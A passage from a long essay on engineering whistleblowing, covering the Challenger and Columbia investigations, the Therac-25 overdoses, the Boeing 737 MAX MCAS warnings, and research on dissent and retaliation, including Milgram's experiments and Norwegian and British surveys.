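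Thiokol also demoted McDonald. Members of Congress then threatened to block all the company's future NASA contracts if it punished the engineers who had spoken out. Thiokol gave way and put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, which he did successfully. Congress was able to protect him because Thiokol depended on NASA, the same dependence that had encouraged its managers to overrule their engineers in January. Boisjoly's situation did not improve, although Rogers publicly criticised the company's treatment of him.

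NASA changed its procedures so that a contractor's objections would reach the people who controlled the launch. In 1987 Boisjoly wrote in The Scientist that neither NASA nor Thiokol had adequately rethought its approach to risk.

### Columbia

*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam weighing less than a kilogram broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 800 kilometres an hour. NASA staff found the strike on film the next day, but the pictures were too blurred to show whether it had damaged the wing.

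Foam had come off the tank on most earlier flights, although the shuttle's original specifications allowed no debris to hit it. Foam had never caused the loss of a crew, and managers had come to treat the dents as a repair job for the ground staff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, saw the pattern Vaughan had described and devoted a chapter to the parallels with *Challenger*.

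Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, helped lead the team that assessed the strike. The team's computer model, Crater, was based on much smaller pieces of debris. It predicted that the foam might have gone through the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because they knew Crater tended to exaggerate damage. They needed images of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have been able to take. On 21 January, Rocha emailed a manager in his own engineering division to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help.

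The Board identified three requests for pictures, including Rocha's, and none succeeded. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures but found no one, because the engineers had not made their requests through her team. On 22 January she had the inquiry to the Defense Department called off.

That day Rocha wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". In it he cited NASA's safety posters, which told staff to speak up if something was not safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers. He told the investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Two days after he wrote the email, his team presented its analysis and the uncertainties in it, and the managers concluded that the strike did not endanger the flight.

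On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in one of the carbon panels along its leading edge, and *Columbia* broke apart over Texas. In his email, Rocha had worried mainly about the tiles under the wing, but a photograph might have revealed the hole. In July, the Board's investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a real panel and knocked a hole in it about 40 centimetres across.

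The Board found that managers had required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA's usual rule was to prove that it was safe. The same had happened before *Challenger*, but Rocha's position was worse in one respect. Boisjoly lacked data that would have taken some time to assemble, whereas a picture might have settled Rocha's question within days, and his managers refused to request one without evidence of danger.

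Pictures might not have saved the crew. At the Board's request, NASA studied whether the shuttle *Atlantis* could have rescued them. It judged this difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the hole within about a week of launch and nothing had gone wrong in the hurried preparations. Some managers had assumed that nobody could repair a damaged wing in orbit, which made pictures seem pointless.

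### Independent authority and the Starliner decision

The changes after *Challenger* had made it easier for a contractor's objection to reach senior officials, but Rocha worked for NASA and never made a formal objection. Michigan Public quotes the investigators as finding barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion". The Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint on the O-rings.

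NASA adopted a version of this. Its engineering, safety and medical authorities now work with each project and also report to headquarters through their own chains of command. Staff who disagree with a decision can file a formal dissent, which can go as far as the agency's head.

These arrangements guarantee dissenters a hearing but don't let them veto a decision. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might still break off from parts of the tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them because he reasoned that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Neither Scolese nor O'Connor appealed. *Discovery* landed safely in July. One safe flight cannot show who was right about a risk of this kind, and the same problem affects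 the later dispute over the Orion capsule's heat shield.

In June 2024, Boeing's new Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station. Helium leaked on the way, and five thrusters failed during the approach. Boeing argued that the capsule could safely bring them home. NASA's engineers disagreed about how likely the thrusters were to fail again, and its managers admitted the disagreement in public while tests continued. In August the managers decided to send Starliner back empty. Bill Nelson, the head of NASA, referred to the two lost shuttles when he announced the decision. The capsule landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

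This time NASA treated uncertainty as a reason against the flight, as Boisjoly had wanted it to in 1986. Caution was easier because NASA could turn to another spacecraft that was already flying astronauts. NASA's own investigation, published in February 2026, was much more critical of how people had treated one another during the decision. Some of the staff interviewed described shouting in meetings and said managers had dismissed views they did not want to hear.

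## Faults in control software: the Therac-25, 1985–1987, and the Boeing 737 MAX, 2015–2019

Rodney Rocha never got the pictures that might have shown the hole in *Columbia*'s wing. Fritz Hager, a hospital physicist in Tyler, Texas, also lacked proof at first. In March 1986, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 burned a patient, and the manufacturer told Hager that this could not have happened. After the machine burned a second patient, Hager and its operator worked out how to make it fail on demand. The manufacturer confirmed the fault within two days of the second accident, and regulators declared the machine defective within a month. Boeing employees raised scattered concerns about the 737 MAX airliner for years, but none of them stopped it, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

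### How the Therac-25 could overdose a patient

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours in two ways. For shallow tumours it aimed a beam of electrons at the patient, and magnets swept the beam about to spread it. For deeper ones, the beam struck a target that turned it into X-rays, which then passed through a filter that evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed an electron beam with about 100 times the current. *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Nancy Leveson's book *Safeware*, describes the turntable that moved the equipment for each treatment into place:

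| Turntable position | Electron beam | Equipment in its path |
|---|---|---|
| Electron treatment | Weak | Magnets that spread the beam |
| X-ray treatment | About 100 times stronger | Target and filter |
| Field light, for positioning the patient | None | A mirror |

If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in either of the other positions, the beam reached the patient without passing through the target and filter. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate electrical circuits to prevent this. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that one person had developed the software over several years. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently ignored programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion,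 without explaining the figure.

The fault in Tyler depended on how fast the operator typed:

1. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, filled in the rest of the prescription and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen.
2. The program took this to mean that she had finished. It chose the settings for a strong X-ray beam and began adjusting the magnets that steer it, which took about 8 seconds.
3. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electron and returned to the bottom, all within those 8 seconds. The program checked for changes only during the first of several delays in adjusting the magnets, so it kept the X-ray settings.
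4. A separate part of the program read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The screen showed the correct prescription and the words "beam ready".

Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two simultaneous tasks finishes first. The software did not check that the beam settings matched the turntable's position. The overdose also overwhelmed the chambers that measured the radiation, so the display showed an underdose.

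### The maker's assurances

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. The first, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician said that was impossible. When the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, the engineers said it could not.

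After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL failed to reproduce the malfunction and guessed that a switch on the turntable had caused it. It modified the switches and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000, while admitting to the FDA that it was not sure of the cause. Staff in Yakima, Washington, trusted this figure when a patient there developed a striped burn that December. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote to them that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

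In Tyler on 21 March 1986, a man came for his ninth treatment after back surgery. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of 202. The operator was used to harmless interruptions (a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days), so she pressed the key to continue. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she did not know that the patient was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. Later simulations suggested that he had received a radiation dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180. He died five months after the accident.

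AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and Hager recalled that AECL denied knowing of any other overexposures. The engineers suggested an electric shock as the cause instead, but an independent firm found no electrical fault. Hager checked that the machine was correctly calibrated, and the hospital put it back into use on 7 April.

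A day of clean tests was very weak evidence. Suppose, as an illustration, that the fault occurred in one treatment out of 10,000. The chance that 100 ordinary test runs would all miss it is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 0.99

The tests were certain to find nothing if the machine had no fault, and almost certain to find nothing even if it had one, so they should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

### Hager and the operator reproduce the fault

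On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for a patient with skin cancer on his face. She heard a loud noise over the repaired intercom, then moaning, and the screen again showed Malfunction 54. The patient said he had seen a flash and felt fire on the side of his face. He died three weeks later.

Hager immediately took the machine out of service, called AECL and started his own investigation. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed. They repeated her entries together and, after much effort, got the message to appear. They found that it depended on how quickly they edited the prescription. Hager practised until he was fast enough to produce it at will, then measured the radiation. His first reading was 804 rads, but the dose had overwhelmed his instrument too. After adjusting it, he measured more than 4,000 rads.

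The next day an AECL engineer called to say that he could not reproduce the error, and Hager explained to him that he had to type faster. Leveson and Turner report that AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam, the kind of overdose it had told hospitals for ten months was impossible.

On 15 April, AECL filed an accident report with the FDA and sent every hospital a letter telling it to disable the cursor-up key by removing the keycap and taping the switch open. On 2 May, the FDA declared the machine defective. It ordered AECL to submit a plan for correcting the machine and to write to its customers again, because the first letter had described neither the defect nor the danger.

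Physicists elsewhere could now look for the same fault. Frank Borger, at the University of Chicago, had a Therac-20 that blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. He tried the odd ways beginners edited their entries and traced the blown fuses to the same programming error. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Borger's discovery was good evidence of the value of the safeguards that AECL had removed. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, a retrospective published thirty years after the accidents, notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in use.

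Therac-25 users formed a group that summer and compared the safety devices they had added themselves. AECL had called one of these redundant, and the users disagreed.

Hager's demonstration led to action on the fault he had found, but AECL was slower to deal with the design as a whole. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position, and that November the Canadian regulator had asked for more hardware interlocks. The machines still lacked these protections in January 1987, when a different error gave a man in Yakima a fatal overdose. A software counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and on that pass the program skipped its check of the turntable. In February, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine. The final corrections included the turntable sensor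 and a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did.

Hager therefore reduced the harm but did not end it. He had also accepted AECL's assurance once before. Leveson and Turner think the software problems might have taken even longer to understand without him. The operator deserves much of the credit too. Hager's hospital does not seem to have resisted him, so he was mainly defying the manufacturer's experts.

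### MCAS and the cost of simulator training

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the wings met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

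The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down until the pilots found a way to disable it.

Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, managers let it work there too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing did not then reanalyse what would happen if a part failed. Boeing had built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, pushed the nose down only once per activation, and let the pilot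 override it by pulling back on the stick.

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Staff agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

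In March 2016, hours after its managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that the system had been made more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

### Warnings about MCAS

Some of the concerns came from authorised representatives, Boeing employees who checked the company's designs on behalf of the FAA. In December 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". It was, and it was still vulnerable when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

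In June 2016, during a test flight, MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft. A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted these concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that the pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", as happened in both crashes.

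In a November 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 included the finding, and at least four representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

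In a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised representatives, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that fear silenced anyone over MCAS in particular, and some may have believed that pilots would cope. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the more powerful version of MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly or had produced the simulator result.

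Boeing replied that it had told the FAA "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen it operate in test flights. The committee accepted that some communications mentioned the change but found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans. An unfinished FAA review in 2019 found no violation of the rules. This finding makes Boeing's conduct easier to defend legally, but it also suggests that the rules were inadequate.

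### Warnings about other defects

In 2013 an engineer asked Boeing to fit the MAX with synthetic airspeed, a computer's estimate of speed that could expose a faulty instrument. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have required simulator training. The system might have helped the Lion Air pilots, whose bad sensor also corrupted their airspeed display, but the engineer was not warning about MCAS. In 2019, after the second crash, Boeing engineer Curtis Ewbank filed an internal ethics complaint about the rejection. It came too late to prevent either accident, though it could help investigators.

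In August 2017 Boeing found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. An authorised representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Before the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the faulty alert and had not told the airlines.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, emailed the programme's general manager, Scott Campbell, to say that schedule pressure was harming quality and that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met in July, Pierson, a retired naval officer, urged a pause in production and said that the military would temporarily stop over problems like these. By Pierson's account, Campbell answered that the military was "not a profit-making organization". Boeing went on increasing production.

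The first crash came three months later. But Pierson had not warned about MCAS, and the faulty sensor on that aircraft came from a repair shop in Florida. He may have been right about the factory without having identified the cause of either crash.

### The crashes and the changes that followed

On 28 October 2018, a bad sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain's log entry did not mention this. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft, countered MCAS more than 20 times and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

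The MAX stayed in service, as the DC-10 had after a cargo door first blew out in flight. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

In September 2019, Boeing announced that its engineers would report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of each aircraft programme. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared readings from both sensors and could activate only once each time they showed a steep angle. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. It also forbids supervisors from interfering with authorised representatives and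 protects manufacturers' employees from retaliation for reporting safety violations.

These changes did not solve the problems in Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, but nobody died. This accident was much closer to what Pierson had feared than either crash was. The FAA limited Boeing to producing 38 MAXs a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

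### Why Hager's demonstration worked

AECL had claimed that an overdose was impossible, so Hager could refute the claim by producing one on demand. AECL's engineers could type the same keys on their own machine, so they did not have to trust him or weigh probabilities, as Thiokol's managers had to with Boisjoly's photographs of soot. The representative at Boeing who asked about a single sensor had only a question, and colleagues could answer that pilots would handle the failure.

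Boeing's engineers could perhaps have built a comparable demonstration by feeding a false reading to the more powerful MCAS in their simulators while pilots who had never heard of the system tried to keep control. But the 2012 test had already shown part of the danger and changed very little. The people who knew of the result worked for Boeing, which stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars if the FAA required simulator training. Hager, by contrast, showed his result to a manufacturer that did not employ him, while Texas health officials were bringing in the FDA.

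Hager could also switch off the machine without anyone's approval while he investigated. The shutdown interrupted some treatments at one hospital. The representatives at Boeing were questioning a design that other people controlled, and changing it could have delayed the whole programme.

Failing to reproduce a fault is poor evidence that a machine is safe, because some faults appear only under conditions nobody has yet identified. AECL failed to reproduce the Hamilton accident and kept its machines in use. Three more patients received overdoses before Hager showed its engineers that they could reproduce an overdose by typing fast enough.

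## Experiments and studies of whistleblowers: who dissents, and whose dissent works

Fritz Hager had a demonstration that the Therac-25's maker could repeat, whereas Boeing's engineers had only questions. Comparing such cases suggests why some dissent works, but any two of them differ in many ways. Psychologists have run experiments that change one condition at a time, and other researchers have surveyed thousands of ordinary employees. Their results suggest that people dissent far more readily when someone else dissents first, and that a report is more likely to work if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. There is much less evidence that dissenters have unusual personalities.

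### Allies in the laboratory

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale University to test how far people would obey an order to hurt someone. *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) compares three versions, each with 40 men from the area. In the baseline version, the experimenter told each man that he was helping with a study of memory. The man had to give another participant an electric shock for every wrong answer, and each shock was stronger than the last, rising in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The other participant was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks, but he protested more and more strongly while the experimenter told the man to continue.

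In the second version, two more accomplices sat beside the man and helped run the memory test. One refused to go on after the 150-volt shock and moved to another part of the room. The other refused after 210 volts, and the experimenter then ordered the man to continue alone. In the third version, both accomplices obeyed throughout.

| Version | Men who went to 450 volts | Men who stopped earlier |
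|---|---|---|
| Alone with the experimenter | 26 | 14 |
| Two peers refuse | 4 | 36 |
| Two peers obey | 29 | 11 |

Of the roughly twenty variations Milgram tried, the one in which two peers refused weakened the experimenter's authority the most. Obedient peers made almost no difference. He suggested that anyone who would have given in to them had already given in to the experimenter.

He listed several possible reasons the refusals were so powerful. They showed the men that it was possible to stop, which some had not considered, and that nothing bad happened to those who did. The accomplices also stayed in the room, so a man who continued had two disapproving people watching him. At work, a dissenter's example can instead discourage others if the dissenter is punished. Employees at Morton Thiokol saw the company take Roger Boisjoly off space work after he testified about *Challenger*.

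Of the 36 men who stopped in the second version, 27 said they would have stopped without the others. But only 14 of 40 stopped when they were alone, so about half of the 27 were probably wrong. Dissenters who describe their decisions years later may also underestimate how much their allies influenced them.

Milgram had worked with Solomon Asch, who asked people to judge the length of lines in front of a group. Scientific American recounts that many gave the same answer as the rest of the group even though they could see it was wrong. According to Knowt's study notes, *Social Influence*, conformity fell by three-quarters if just one of Asch's accomplices gave the correct answer. The notes are a weak source for the exact figure, but Milgram also called the effect of a single partner powerful.

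The night before the *Challenger* launch, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. These experiments suggest that one engineer's objection might have made it easier for others to object, but they do not show that the managers would then have changed their minds.

### Objections to Milgram's procedure

Milgram deceived his subjects and caused some of them distress. One man who obeyed said afterwards he had thought the victim was having a heart attack. The psychologist Diana Baumrind and others criticised the ethics of the research, and university review boards have since discouraged experiments like it.

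Researchers also dispute what the results mean. PsyPost's *Human obedience* describes an essay by the psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher, who argue that people do terrible things partly out of enthusiasm, not just because they are ordered to. One of Milgram's subjects fits this account, since he felt a special obligation to help the experimenter finish after both accomplices refused to continue. Managers who overrule a warning may likewise believe in the project, in which case urging them to disobey would not address their motive.

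The rate of obedience also depends heavily on the procedure. When the subject only ran the memory test and someone else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 complied, the highest figure in the project according to the Dublin Review of Books. This version may be the closest to a large company, where few employees carry out the harmful act themselves. But in *Defying Unjust Authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), only 30% of people obeyed to the end when told to insult another participant instead of shocking him. Milgram's baseline of 65% is therefore not a general measure of human obedience. Comparing his versions gives stronger evidence, because little changed between them except the peers' behaviour. Milgram's subjects also had little to lose by stopping, since they kept their $4.50 either way.

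### What people predict and what they do

*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) describes a milder experiment that also let people report the experimenter. The researchers recruited 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam. A stern experimenter told each student about a study in Rome that had cut six people off from all sight and sound. All six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had refused to stop when two of them asked. He now wanted to repeat the study on students.

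He asked each student to write a message persuading friends to take part. The message had to include at least two words such as "exciting" or "superb", and it could not mention the harmful effects. He then left the student alone in a room with a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to an ethics committee. The study in Rome was invented, and nobody sent the messages.

The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do:

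| Response | What students said they would do | What they expected of the average student | What students in the experiment did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Of the 14 students (9.4%) who reported the study, nine had first written the message the experimenter asked for. In total, 123 of the 149 students, or 83%, wrote it. Surveys that ask employees whether they would report a danger may therefore greatly overstate how many would.

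Most of the 21 students who refused seemed to lose interest in everything else in the room, including the forms. The researchers suggest that these students may not have realized they could do more. By refusing, they avoided doing wrong themselves, but the experimenter could still ask someone else, just as the Manhattan Project could continue after Joseph Rotblat left.

The students also took personality tests, which measured honesty, agreeableness and four other traits. The scores did not differ significantly among those who complied, refused or reported. Only 35 students refused or reported, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The researchers thought they would have needed more than 250 participants to detect one reliably.

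### What makes a report effective?

The laboratory experiments measured whether people dissented, not whether their dissent stopped the harm. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, Near and Miceli (1995) called research on that second question "woefully absent". They counted a report as effective if the wrongdoing ended within a reasonable time and at least partly because of the report. They proposed that success would depend on how powerful and credible the whistleblower was, how good the evidence was, and how much the organisation depended on the wrongdoer. They also expected a powerful recipient to make a report more effective, provided the recipient supported the whistleblower.

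Later tests gave mixed results, and *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) reviews several of them. In 2002, Miceli and Near compared internal and external reports in three field studies of American federal employees and North American auditors and found no significant difference in effectiveness. In 1998, Terry Dworkin and Melissa Baucus had studied 33 legal cases and found that external reports triggered investigations and changes more often than internal ones. But all 33 whistleblowers had lost their jobs, and most of those who reported internally had complained directly to managers involved in the wrongdoing. A different manager might have acted.

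Norwegian surveys gave more encouraging results for a time. Skivenes and Trygstad (2010), in *When Whistle-blowing works*, studied public employees in Norway, where 36% of those who reported misconduct had to do so again because nothing had improved. They found little support for the idea that a reporter's power explains success. In a later analysis of 6,000 employees, *Explaining whistle blowing processes in the Norwegian labour market* (Skivenes and Trygstad, 2015), they again found that individual power mattered little, while a person's position and the workplace's institutions did matter. Trygstad and Ødegård (2019), in *Whistleblowing in Norwegian working life 2018*, collected results from a decade of surveys:

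| Survey | Reporters who said it helped put things right | Reporters who suffered sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Matthiesen and colleagues, 2008 | 51% | 18% |
| Fafo, 2010 | 50% | 13% |
| Bjørkelo and colleagues, 2010 | 59% | 7% |
| Freedom of speech survey, 2013 | 52% | 12% |
| Fafo, 2016 | 36% | 25% |
| Fafo, 2018 | 39% | 19% |

Norwegian law has given employees a right to report wrongdoing since 2007, but this did not prevent the later decline. Trygstad and Ødegård suggest that people may now save their reports for more serious matters, which managers resist harder, or that workplaces may have become less tolerant of criticism. The most common complaint in 2018 was destructive management. That is a very different problem from a faulty O-ring, so success in reporting one may not predict success in reporting the other.

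### Reporting again and again

Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied 868 people who had raised a concern at work and called a British advice line in 2009 or 2010. The line's advisers had noted whom each caller told and what happened next. More than half the callers (484) had raised the concern at least twice, 142 at least three times, and 22 four times. Of the 1,516 reports they made, 81% stayed inside the organisation. Just over half the callers went first to their line manager, and many then tried someone more senior.

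The most common result of a report was that nobody did anything. After a first report, 16% of callers believed they had prompted a serious investigation, compared with 25% after a second. Persistence may have helped, but people with stronger evidence may also have been more likely to report again. Regulators seemed more effective than most other recipients, particularly if the caller had already reported the problem elsewhere. Internal specialists such as auditors opened many investigations, but callers distrusted at least half of those investigations.

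By the third attempt, callers most often used a formal grievance procedure. Vandekerckhove and Phillips consider this a poor choice because it requires the employee to prove a complaint. They regard a whistleblower as a witness, who should only have to pass on what they know. NASA's managers put Boisjoly in a similar position when they expected him to prove that the joint would fail.

These callers had unusually poor results because people whose managers fixed the problem had no reason to call. The British figures therefore can't be compared directly with Norway's, which came from surveys of employees in general.

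### Thirty successful whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) took the opposite approach and studied people whose reports had succeeded. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower support organisation. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent one and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 pieces of information.

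In a sample of 30 whistleblowers, the typical one was about 45, well educated and employed by a large organisation. At least 87% had some moral motive, and at least a third also held a grudge. Only four (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified.

At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) suffered retaliation. Another three may have, which would bring the share to 67%, but information about them is missing. At least six lost their jobs unjustly and four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

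Half of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Beri and Baker point out that their sample contains no failures, so it cannot show whether reporting outside, or any other choice, helped them succeed.

Suppose that another 90 people reported similar wrongdoing and failed. Of the 30 who succeeded, 25 ended outside the organisation and five inside. What this says about going outside depends entirely on what the other 90 did:

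| Where the 90 failures ended | Success rate outside | Success rate inside | Effect of going outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 outside, 15 inside | 25 of 100 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | None |
| 25 outside, 65 inside | 25 of 50 (50%) | 5 of 70 (7%) | Helps greatly |
| 85 outside, 5 inside | 25 of 110 (23%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | Hurts |

All three rows fit the data equally well. Beri and Baker tried to reduce the problem by comparing each person's early, unsuccessful reports with the last one. That helps a little, because it shows that internal reports had often failed first. But the British callers also turned to more independent recipients as they went on, and most of them had not succeeded, so this pattern cannot by itself explain success.

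Newspapers rarely cover a problem that a manager quietly fixed, so a list of notable whistleblowers will also overrepresent people who went outside their institutions.

### How common is retaliation?

Estimates of the share of whistleblowers who are punished range from 7% in one Norwegian survey to about two-thirds in Beri and Baker's sample. Brita Bjørkelo, a Norwegian researcher, discusses this gap in *Selected papers from the International Whistleblowing Research Network conference* (Lewis and Vandekerckhove, 2017). Random samples of employees usually show that most whistleblowers escape punishment, while samples of severe or well-known cases show that most are punished. Both can be right, because most whistleblowers in a random sample told their manager about an ordinary problem.

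Surveys of current employees probably miss some of the worst outcomes, since whistleblowers who lost their jobs may no longer be working. Bjørkelo cites preliminary results in which whistleblowers who were not working had suffered more than those still employed. Some apparent retaliation may also have started before the employee reported anything. In another preliminary study, employees who had already been bullied were more likely to become whistleblowers later.

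The higher figures are probably the better guide for someone who plans to accuse a powerful company of endangering the public. An employee who mentions a broken guard rail to a supervisor can expect something closer to the Norwegian figures.

### Stronger and weaker findings

The evidence on allies is the most consistent, because it comes from both laboratories and workplaces. In two studies of employees and a laboratory study, Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) found that supervisors and co-workers both strongly affected whether people reported misconduct internally. The effect worked through employees' fear of retaliation, not through a belief that reporting would be futile. All this research concerns whether people dissent. Allies plausibly also help to persuade decision-makers, which fits the support William LeMessurier had from other engineers, but nobody has tested this as carefully.

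Miceli and Near's 1985 survey showed that good evidence also makes people more likely to report. In a 2012 field study described in The Psychologist, they and two colleagues found that employees also considered how much leverage they had. Doubts from co-workers discouraged them from reporting. The case that evidence helps whistleblowers succeed rests more on individual histories like Hager's than on these surveys.

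The British data, the 33 legal cases and Near and Miceli's model suggest that it matters whether the recipient of a report can act on it. Whether the recipient is inside or outside the organisation may matter less, which would explain why Miceli and Near found no difference between the two in 2002. Even a recipient with the power to act can get more reports than it can handle. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received about 25,000 tips in 2024 and paid awards to 47 people.

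Anonymity is harder to assess. Famous cases underrepresent people who stayed anonymous, so the 13% in Beri and Baker's sample is weak evidence of how many want anonymity or how well it works. In the Amsterdam experiment, nine students who would not refuse openly were willing to post a form in secret, which suggests that anonymity makes some people more willing to report. But every form was anonymous, so nobody knows how many would have signed one. Anonymity can also fail. Most of the British callers who used a confidential channel had already told a manager, who could guess where the report came from. Hager answered the Therac-25 engineers' questions about the evidence, which is harder to do anonymously.

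The evidence on financial rewards mostly concerns whether people report. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report, but the results conflict on whether money weakens moral motives. In their own sample, 27% had some financial motive, and only four people used legal procedures that could have paid them. They recommend rewards anyway, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalty, has recovered billions of dollars. Such rewards require a broken law and a fine, so Dan Applegate, who warned about a cargo door that regulators had approved and that had not yet killed anyone, would probably have earned nothing.

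## Mistaken warnings and the risk of acting alone

Dan Applegate was right about the DC-10's cargo door, and Roger Boisjoly was right about the space shuttle's O-rings. But for every engineer like them, there may be many who warned just as firmly about dangers that did not exist. Nobody has counted these mistaken warnings. Acting on all of them would also do harm. Patients go without useful drugs when a regulator is too cautious, and a company that rebuilt every part someone doubted might never finish a product.

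### When is it worth stopping?

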